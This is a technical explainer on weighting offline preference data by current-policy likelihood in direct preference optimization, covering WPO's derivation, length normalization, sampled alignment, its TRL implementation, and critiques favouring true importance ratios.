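# Weighting offline preference data by policy likelihood in direct preference optimization

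## DPO, its implicit reward model and the problem of old data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, sampling new text from it throughout. DPO trains the language model on a fixed dataset of comparisons, as in ordinary supervised learning, without a separate reward model or sampling.

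The dataset stays fixed while the model changes. Other models often wrote the responses, and the model being trained may drift further from them until it would rarely produce many of the responses it is learning from. Some methods keep these old comparisons and multiply each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how probable its responses are under the current model, so that the weighted data approximates fresh samples from that model. The form of the DPO loss determines what such a weight can change.

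### From preferences to the loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model is called a *policy* when it is treated as this distribution. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses. An annotator (a person or another model) has marked one response as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as dispreferred, $y_l$.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, links these labels to a hidden numerical reward $r^*$:

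$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, and DPO makes use of this property.

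RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes a learned reward $r$ minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the starting model, which developers have usually already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

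This problem has a closed-form solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

With this expression in place of $r$, the objective for a single prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$. The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate. But both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains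 contains only policies. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimum, the part of the reward that survives is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the *implicit reward*. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under this reward, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_\theta}\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

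For each pair, $\Delta_\theta$ measures how much higher the implicit reward is for the preferred response than for the rejected one, and the loss shrinks as this difference grows. The same network serves as both the policy and the reward model, so any change to one changes the other.

A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaled by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. DPO therefore already weights pairs by how badly the implicit reward misorders them, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. The factor does not account for how likely the responses are under the current policy. If both responses in a pair become a million times less probable, the difference between their implicit rewards stays the same, and so does the pair's weight.

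### A regression on the pairs in the dataset

The original DPO paper also includes a proof that, under mild assumptions, for every reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it by a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof does not establish how much of that reward the data determine.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write DPO as a logistic regression in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their formulation uses a vector with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and response, holding the value of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each preference pair is a row of a data matrix, with $+1$ in the column of the preferred response, $-1$ in the column of the dispreferred one and zeros everywhere else. The matrix has one row per pair, but the number of columns grows exponentially with the length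 of the text. A response that occurs in no pair has a column of zeros, so the loss has no term for it.

Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other $y_2$ to $y_1$. The loss is at its minimum whenever the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal. If the reference policy gives those two responses equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them attains the minimum. So does a policy that puts nearly all its probability on $y_3$, which no annotator compared with anything, and splits the rest evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$. In a real network, the parameters link one response to another, so the implicit reward of $y_3$ depends on how the network generalizes. That reward does not appear in the loss, which is why the *coverage* of a dataset (how far it contains the responses that the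 trained policy favours) matters so much for offline methods.

### Current, reference and data policy

Three distributions are easy to confuse. The *current policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, at a given step. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model in the loss. The *data policy* $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model or mixture of models that generated the responses in the dataset.

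In the textbook version of DPO, developers sample both responses from the reference policy, collect labels and then train. The policy that generated the data, the reference policy and the policy being trained are therefore identical at the first step. The dataset is then *on-policy*, meaning its responses are samples from the current policy. After one update it is, strictly speaking, *off-policy*, and it becomes more so as training continues.

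Practice has departed from the textbook setup since the first DPO experiments. To test summarization of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. For dialogue, they used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic whose responses came from an unknown language model. They had no matching SFT model for this dataset, so they made a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the policy that generated the data, but does not eliminate it.

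The gap between the reference policy and the data policy is clear with UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained on a version with 63,000 pairs whose responses came from other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their reference policy was a single fine-tuned model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the data policy was a mixture of models, some far larger. They object that DPO treats pairs the current policy might well generate the same as pairs it would almost never generate, and they propose weighting pairs by their likelihood under the current policy.

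The distinction matters for any formula that divides by a probability. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assume that the responses come from the reference policy, so they put its probability in the denominator of their weight. The weight is the exact correction when that assumption holds. It would not be exact for pairs written by GPT-4 and Llama 2, because the probability that a small reference model assigns to a GPT-4 answer does not measure how often the mixture of models produces that answer.

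### Importance weighting

The correction rests on an identity from statistics. Suppose the samples come from a distribution $P_0$ but the quantity of interest is an average under $P_1$. Multiplying and dividing by $P_0$ inside the sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\big[\ell(z)\big] = \sum_z P_1(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z P_0(z)\,\frac{P_1(z)}{P_0(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}\!\left[\frac{P_1(z)}{P_0(z)}\,\ell(z)\right]$$

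The ratio $P_1/P_0$ is the *importance weight*. Say a data policy writes terse answers 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time, the current policy does the reverse, and the average loss is 0.2 on terse answers and 1.0 on long ones. The plain average over the old data is 0.36. Weighting terse answers by 0.25 and long ones by 4 changes it to 0.84, which equals the average loss under the current policy, without sampling any new answers.

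Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out the weight for preference pairs. When the data policy samples the two responses independently, it is

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The probability of the prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The probability of the label also cancels, because an annotator's verdict on two given texts does not depend on which model wrote them. The identity holds only if the data policy gives some probability to everything the current policy can write. Language models formally satisfy this condition because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero. However, this only guarantees coverage with unlimited samples, and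 a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear among 63,000 pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters fits human preferences perfectly, which is the more realistic case. The best fit then depends on which responses are used to measure error. Even with unlimited data, an unweighted fit converges to the best approximation on the old responses, which is generally not the best one on the responses the policy now produces. If the model could represent the true reward exactly, an unweighted fit would find it given enough data, and it would be correct under both distributions, so weights would only add noise. Ackermann and colleagues retrain a separate reward model at intervals as the policy changes. In DPO the reward model and the policy are the same network, so the weights' target distribution shifts with every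 update of the reward.

### Overoptimization

The characteristic failure of training against an imperfect reward is *overoptimization*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls and then falls. To measure this without paying for vast numbers of human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this *gold reward model* to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

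The gold score rose, peaked and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning it followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling (generating $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score), so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization across methods. The set-up is limited because the gold score measures agreement with one particular model.

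Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The gain therefore stops growing once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, and ten times as much data raises that threshold by only about 2.3. They also prove an upper bound of this form in a simplified model where the rewards of different responses are independent. The bound holds however one uses the comparisons, so reweighting the same $M$ pairs could at most bring a training method closer to it. Real rewards are not independent across similar responses, so the bound may not apply exactly in practice, but it suggests that reweighting old comparisons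 is not a substitute for collecting new ones.

DPO has no separate proxy reward model to exploit, and its inventors left open whether it overoptimizes. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that it does, at least for the models of the time. They trained Pythia models (a family of open research models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO, which has a squared loss, and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. They used seven values of $\beta$ to get a range of KL divergences, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, runs with a loose KL constraint mostly did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest hardly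 overoptimized under IPO. Trends were similar with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Anthropic's dialogue data, though all of these models are small by present standards.

In the same study's toy problem, which has a single preference between two sequences, all three losses lowered the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data.

Checking how often the implicit reward ranks pairs correctly may not reveal such failures. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between that accuracy and the win rate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain how a model can rank well but generate poorly. It describes a model trained to tell valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every point of a graph once). The model's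 implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, yet the model could not generate a single valid cycle. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the model's probability for a response to the reference policy's, which can be high even when the model's probability is negligible.

Accuracy on new responses still matters because a changing policy produces them. Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to the same network and train on the same data with the same loss. In a controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the dispreferred ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones fell to about 2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Raising the probability of particular tokens lowers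 the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including synonyms, so training can make a paraphrase of a preferred response less likely. The test used only eight hand-written responses, and the effect was milder on real data. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on held-out chat pairs and, in most cases, on paraphrased or translated pairs, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. This problem limits weighting, which can favour old pairs that are likely under the current policy but can't label the new wording that the policy uses.

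*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more recent benchmark, gives similar results. It tests whether reward models pick the response that matches the style a prompt calls for. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, an open model of 8 billion parameters trained with DPO, was correct on 55.4% of pairs, compared with 62.7% for an explicit reward model on the same backbone. When the task was to pick the best of four responses, the scores were 31.1% and 39.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. The benchmark varies only style, so the scores reflect sensitivity to wording more than judgement of substance.

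## Using the policy's own likelihood as the weight

The exact importance weight for a preference pair requires the data policy's probability for both responses. For UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of source models, those probabilities are unavailable. In 2024, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues proposed Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which instead uses a *likelihood weight* that depends only on how probable the pair's two responses are under the current policy.

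### Resampling the dataset from the current policy

Zhou and colleagues derive the weight from a thought experiment. It starts by turning the preference dataset $D$ into a labelling function:

$$f(x,y_1,y_2)=\begin{cases} y_1\succ y_2 & \text{if } (x,y_1,y_2)\in D\\ y_2\succ y_1 & \text{if } (x,y_2,y_1)\in D\\ \text{no label} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here each entry of $D$ lists a prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred response, in that order. To build a new dataset, the procedure draws a prompt uniformly from $D$, samples two responses independently from the current policy and looks the pair up. It keeps the pair if $f$ gives a label and discards it otherwise. After enough repetitions, it runs ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs. The new dataset contains only responses sampled from the current policy, with labels from the original annotators.

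Nobody could run this procedure on real text. A 200-token response with a typical token probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about $10^{-31}$, so two such responses would come up together about once in $10^{62}$ attempts. But the result is easy to calculate. The two responses can appear in either order, so for a given prompt the chance of drawing a particular pair is $2\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The factor of 2 and the chance of drawing each prompt are the same for every pair, so each surviving pair occurs in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. If one pair has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 and another has 0.05 and 0.04, the products are 0.02 and 0.002, and the first pair appears ten times as often.

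Writing $w_i$ for the product and $\ell_i$ for the DPO loss of pair $i$, the average loss over the resampled dataset is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is a weighted average over the original pairs, which needs no sampling at all.

The derivation treats the dataset as a lookup table in which each pair counts once. It has no term for how often the data policy produces a response, so the weight is the numerator of the exact importance weight without its denominator. The discarding step also removes nearly everything that the current policy would write, keeping only the old responses that it would reproduce word for word. The resampled data therefore contains no new responses, and is on-policy only in that the old pairs appear with the frequencies that the current policy would give them.

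### The objective and why its weights are detached

WPO multiplies the DPO loss of each pair by a weight for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_\theta}\big)\Big]$$

In the thought experiment, $w(x,y)$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, though Zhou and colleagues use a different version in practice. The objective does not divide by the sum of the weights. Within a single step, this omission only rescales the gradient, and Adam-family optimizers cancel much of a constant rescaling because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients.

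Because the weights come from the model being trained, they change at every step, and a gradient could flow through them. Zhou and colleagues prevent this with *detached weights*, which the software treats as constants when it computes the gradient. Without detachment, the product rule would give two terms for each pair, where $w$ now stands for the product of the two weights and $\ell$ for the loss:

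$$\nabla_\theta (w\,\ell)=w\,\nabla_\theta \ell+\ell\,\nabla_\theta w$$

The first term is the weighted DPO gradient. The second reduces the weight, and so the loss, by making both responses less probable, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. A policy could then bring the loss near zero without learning any preference, by giving negligible probability to every pair in the dataset.

This second term can be far larger than the first. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so $\Delta_\theta=0$ and $\ell=\log 2\approx 0.69$. With $\beta=0.01$, the value Zhou and colleagues use, the DPO term raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a coefficient of $\beta/2=0.005$ times the weight. If the weight is the raw product of probabilities, the second term lowers that log-probability with a coefficient of 0.69 times the weight, about 139 times as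 large. Both responses would become less likely from the first step.

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler case of the same problem. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies the loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token, according to the *Paper Index* for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for fine-tuning language models. The formula there applies a stop-gradient operator to the probability. Without it, the loss on a token with probability $p$ would be $-p\log p$, which is 0.23 at $p=0.1$ and 0.05 at $p=0.01$, so training on a correct but unlikely token would make it even less likely. With the operator, the update always raises the token's probability, by an amount that depends on the weight.

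In WPO, detaching the weight leaves the gradient $w\,\nabla_\theta\ell$. This matches the thought experiment, in which the policy first generates the data and DPO then trains on it as a fixed set. Detachment also makes the reported loss a poor measure of progress, because the loss can still fall when the weights fall, even though the gradient has no term that lowers them. This is likely in practice because DPO typically widens the gap between two responses by making the dispreferred one less probable rather than the preferred one more probable, as Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* notes. When the dispreferred response becomes less probable, the pair's weight falls along with its loss.

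### Length normalization

The raw probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length. At a typical token probability of 0.68, a 100-token response is about $5.6\times10^{16}$ times as probable as a 200-token one. With raw probabilities as weights, a few short pairs would supply almost the whole gradient, and the weight of an ordinary pair of long responses would round to zero in single-precision arithmetic.

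WPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}=\big(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_{|y|}\big)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the policy's probability for the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If a response has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.216, and the response's weight is the fourth root of that, about 0.68. A second response with probabilities 0.9, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1 has a product of 0.00225 and a weight of about 0.22. The raw probabilities differ by a factor of 96, but the normalized weights by a factor of 3.1. If the two responses formed a preference pair, the pair's weight would be about $0.68\times0.22\approx0.15$.

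Length normalization also appears in reinforcement learning. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) takes the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under an older one, and raises that ratio to the power $1/|y|$ for the same reason, according to Hugging Face.

However, the normalized weight no longer gives the frequencies in the thought experiment. Raising a probability to the power $1/|y|$ compresses differences, severely for long responses. If two 200-token responses each become a million times less probable, the pair becomes a trillion times rarer in the thought experiment, but its normalized weight falls by only about 13%. The derivation therefore supports giving more weight to likelier pairs but doesn't determine how much more, so the form of the weight has to be judged by its results.

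Length normalization does not remove the need for detachment either. It divides the unwanted gradient term by the number of tokens, but at $\beta=0.01$ that term is still larger than the DPO term at the first step for any preferred response shorter than about 139 tokens.

### Greedy and sampled alignment

Even a response sampled from the current policy can have a low normalized weight. If a prompt asks for the opening of a story, many words could plausibly come next, so each has a low probability, whereas nearly every token in a standard formula is predictable. In the thought experiment, both kinds of on-policy response count equally once they enter the dataset, but with normalized probabilities as weights, the story counts for much less than the formula.

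Zhou and colleagues correct for this with *weight alignment*, which divides each token's probability by a measure of how confident the policy is at that position. They test two such measures. Greedy alignment uses the probability of the most likely token:

$$w_{\text{greedy}}(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t}\frac{p_t}{\max_{v}\pi_t(v)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $\pi_t(v)$ is the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The weight equals one if every token in the response is the policy's top choice and is lower otherwise. Sampled alignment divides by the sum of squared probabilities:

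$$w_{\text{sampled}}(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t}\frac{p_t}{\sum_{v}\pi_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

The sum of squares is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy, because the average weights each token's probability $\pi_t(v)$ by the chance of drawing that token, which is also $\pi_t(v)$. The ratio therefore compares the probability of the token in the dataset with the average probability of a token the policy would sample.

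Suppose the policy has only two candidate tokens at each position in the two four-token responses above. For the first response, whose tokens are all at least as likely as their alternatives, the weight rises from 0.68 to 1.00 under greedy alignment and 1.10 under sampled alignment. The second response contains two tokens that the policy would rarely sample, and its weight rises only from 0.22 to 0.28 and 0.29, respectively. Alignment removes the penalty for positions where the policy is uncertain but keeps most of the penalty for tokens that are much less likely than their alternatives.

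Sampled alignment is meant to give on-policy responses a weight of about one. It achieves this exactly for the arithmetic mean of the token ratios, since the average of $\pi_t(v)$ divided by itself is one. But the weight is a geometric mean, so what counts is the average of the logarithm. For a token sampled from the policy, and with the context left out of the notation, this is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)-\log\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2 = H_2-H_1$$

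where $H_1=-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$ is the Shannon entropy and $H_2=-\log\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. Both measure how widely the policy spreads its probability. By Jensen's inequality $H_2$ is never larger than $H_1$, and the two are equal only when all the tokens with any probability are equally likely. The average log weight of an on-policy token is therefore at most zero.

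At a position where one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.82. The more likely token gets a ratio of 1.10 and the other gets 0.12. The log weight averaged over samples is about $-0.13$, so a long on-policy response made up of such positions would have a weight near 0.88, and a pair of such responses would have a weight near 0.78. Greedy alignment gives an average log weight of $-0.22$ at the same position and a pair weight of 0.64.

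The shortfall is much larger when the distribution has a long tail. If one token has probability 0.5 and 500 others share the rest equally, the average log weight under sampled alignment is about $-2.4$. A single position like this has little effect on a long response, but text with many such positions would still get less weight than predictable text, even when the policy wrote it. Sampled alignment reduces the bias against open-ended prompts but doesn't eliminate it.

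The weight can also exceed one. The top token's probability is always at least the sum of the squared token probabilities, so a response that follows the policy's top choice at every position has a weight of at least one under sampled alignment. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, a pair of such responses has a weight of 1.20, compared with 0.78 for a pair of ordinary samples. Sampled alignment therefore gives more weight to old responses that resemble the policy's most predictable output than to those that resemble its typical output.

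### What alignment added in the ablation

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with each variant and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2. For each of the benchmark's 805 prompts, a GPT-4 model judges whether the response is better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

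| Weight | Each token's probability is divided by | Average log weight of an on-policy token (0.9/0.1 example) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | – | – | 20.6% |
| No alignment | 1 | −0.33 | 22.0% |
| Greedy alignment | the highest token probability | −0.22 | 23.0% |
| Sampled alignment | the sum of squared probabilities | −0.13 | 24.4% |

As the argument for alignment predicts, win rates rise as the weights of on-policy responses get closer to one. The full method's win rate is 3.8 points higher than DPO's. Weighting by normalized probability contributes 1.4 of those points, and sampled alignment, a correction that the thought experiment does not specify, contributes the other 2.4.

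The individual steps are small, though. If each of the 805 prompts counted as a win or a loss, a win rate of 22% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing every variant on the same prompts makes the differences more reliable than they would be with separate prompts, but a step of 1.0 or 1.4 points on one benchmark is still weak evidence for preferring one variant over the next. The 3.8-point difference between DPO and sampled alignment is more convincing, and Zhou and colleagues made sampled alignment their default.

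### Other preference losses

The thought experiment changes which pairs enter the training data and how often, but not the loss computed on them, so the same weights can multiply other losses. Zhou and colleagues extend the method to three of these.

IPO's squared loss pulls the difference between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. The loss still has one term per pair, so the product $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$ still multiplies that term.

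SimPO has no reference policy. Its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability of the response's tokens, and its loss trains the policy to give the preferred response a reward that exceeds the other's by a set margin. That average is also the logarithm of WPO's normalized weight before alignment. In weighted SimPO without alignment, the loss therefore depends on the ratio of the two weights and is multiplied by their product. Because the product is detached, the gradient can lower the weighted loss by increasing the ratio but not by shrinking the product.

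KTO learns from single responses that annotators have marked as desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. The thought experiment then needs only one sample per prompt, which is kept if the dataset has a label for it. The kept responses occur in proportion to their own probabilities, so each loss term gets a single factor $w(x,y)$. An unlikely response therefore doesn't reduce the weight of any other response. If two responses have weights of 0.68 and 0.22, a pair containing them has a weight of only 0.15, whereas KTO would count each response at its own weight.

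### The option in TRL

Version 0.12.0 of Hugging Face's TRL library added WPO as an option in its DPO trainer, which users turn on by setting `use_weighting=True` (release notes, *Major and breaking changes*). The weighting requires no extra pass through the model, since the DPO loss already needs the token probabilities and the sum of squares comes from the same output. TRL can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once, before training, but it must recompute the weights at every step because they depend on the current policy.

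The Hugging Face documentation describes the weight in two ways. The parameter list refers to "the policy's length-normalized sequence probabilities", which would be WPO without alignment, but the full formula uses sampled alignment. The formula shows no stop-gradient operator, although the one for Dynamic Fine-Tuning in the same guide does. Anyone who reimplements WPO from the formula alone would need to add that operator.

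The formula also has no upper limit on the weight, so it is worth checking whether an implementation adds one. Capping a pair's weight at one would depart from the published objective. It would remove the extra weight for highly predictable pairs and leave unlikely pairs unchanged. The pair of top-choice responses in the earlier example would drop from 1.20 to 1.00, closer to the 0.78 of a pair of ordinary samples, which is arguably nearer to the aim of weighting on-policy pairs equally. The ablation has no capped variant, so its win rates can't be used to judge whether a cap helps.

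Reproducing the published set-up requires changing $\beta$ as well as turning on the option. TRL's default $\beta$ is 0.1, ten times the value in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and Hugging Face lists $\beta=0.01$ with the logistic loss as the settings to use. The value of $\beta$ affects how much the likelihood weight matters relative to DPO's own weighting factor. Suppose training has widened the gap between the two log ratios in a pair to 20. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO's factor has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, so it barely distinguishes this pair from a new one, and the relative weights of pairs depend mostly on their likelihoods. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor has fallen to 0.12, and pairs that the model already orders correctly lose most of their influence whatever their likelihood.

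DPO with a low $\beta$ can also overoptimize early in training, as it did in the summarization experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues. The recommended settings keep TRL's default of three passes through the data, so anyone using them has reason to evaluate early checkpoints too.

Truncation can also change the weights. By default, the trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, according to Hugging Face. Any part of a response past that limit has no effect on the response's weight.

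The option works with the DPO trainer's other losses, including IPO, except for two based on optimal transport. Those two are probably excluded because they sort scores across a batch before comparing them, so a term in the loss no longer corresponds to a single pair whose weight could multiply it. SimPO and KTO have separate trainers in TRL, so the DPO setting does not cover Zhou and colleagues' extensions to them.

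## Dividing by the probability under the data policy

WPO's weight contains the current policy's probability for each response but not the data policy's. In an appendix to their paper on reward modelling, Ackermann and colleagues argue that this makes the correction wrong. WPO aims at the average DPO loss over pairs that the current policy would write. If the pairs come from another policy, recovering that average takes a *ratio weight*, which divides the current policy's probability by the data policy's for both responses. With $\ell$ for the DPO loss of a pair, the two quantities for one prompt are

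$$\text{target: } \sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\,\ell \qquad\qquad \text{WPO: } \sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi_{\text{data}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y_2)\,\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\,\ell$$

Under WPO, a pair has a large influence only if its responses are probable under both the current policy and the data policy. The two sums agree, up to a constant factor, only if the data policy gives every response the same probability. The objection also applies to WPO's length-normalized and aligned weights. Sampled alignment divides by a probability under the current policy, not the data policy.

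Ackermann and colleagues still call the likelihood weight a reasonable heuristic. They accept that assuming a uniform data policy may be sensible when nobody knows which policy generated the data, but add that developers usually do know. In their own language-model experiments, they limit variance by raising the exact ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into about 1.01.

### An example with three responses

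Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The data policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Two draws of the same response leave nothing to compare, so only the pairs AB, AC and BC matter. The current policy produces AB, in either order, with probability $2\times0.2\times0.3=0.12$, AC with probability 0.20 and BC with probability 0.30. The usable pairs in on-policy data would therefore be about 19% AB, 32% AC and 48% BC.

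Among pairs sampled from the data policy, AB, AC and BC have shares of 61%, 30% and 9%, so BC, the pair that the current policy would produce most often, is the rarest in the data. Likelihood weights of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.15 change the shares to 46%, 38% and 16%, which moves BC less than a fifth of the way to its on-policy share. The ratio weights of 0.43, 1.43 and 7.5 recover the on-policy shares exactly.

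Zhou and colleagues' derivation of WPO counts each pair in the dataset once, so this doesn't mean they made an algebraic mistake. If the dataset contains AB, AC and BC once each, the likelihood weights alone produce the on-policy shares. The ratio weights overshoot in that case, because they correct for a difference in frequency that the dataset doesn't have.

| Weight | Shares of AB, AC and BC when the data policy samples the pairs | Shares when each pair occurs once |
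|---|---|---|
| None | 61%, 30%, 9% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Likelihood | 46%, 38%, 16% | 19%, 32%, 48% |
| Ratio | 19%, 32%, 48% | 5%, 15%, 80% |
| On-policy target | 19%, 32%, 48% | 19%, 32%, 48% |

A uniform data policy would also produce the three pairs equally often, so the dataset with one copy of each fits the exception that Ackermann and colleagues allow, even though a different process produced it. In general, the right denominator is the probability that a pair entered the dataset, by whatever process.

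### Which case long text resembles

A preference dataset of long responses contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and the data policy determined which ones. It looks like the example dataset in which each pair occurs once, because long responses almost never repeat word for word, but the example dataset contains every possible pair.

Suppose A, B and C are three styles of answer, each with a million equally likely wordings. A developer collects 1,000 pairs that compare two different styles. No pair is likely to occur twice, but about 610 compare A with B, 300 A with C and 90 B with C. Each wording's probability is its style's probability divided by a million, so the likelihood weights have the same proportions as before, and the shares are again 46%, 38% and 16%. The ratio weights still give 19%, 32% and 48%, because the million cancels from the numerator and denominator.

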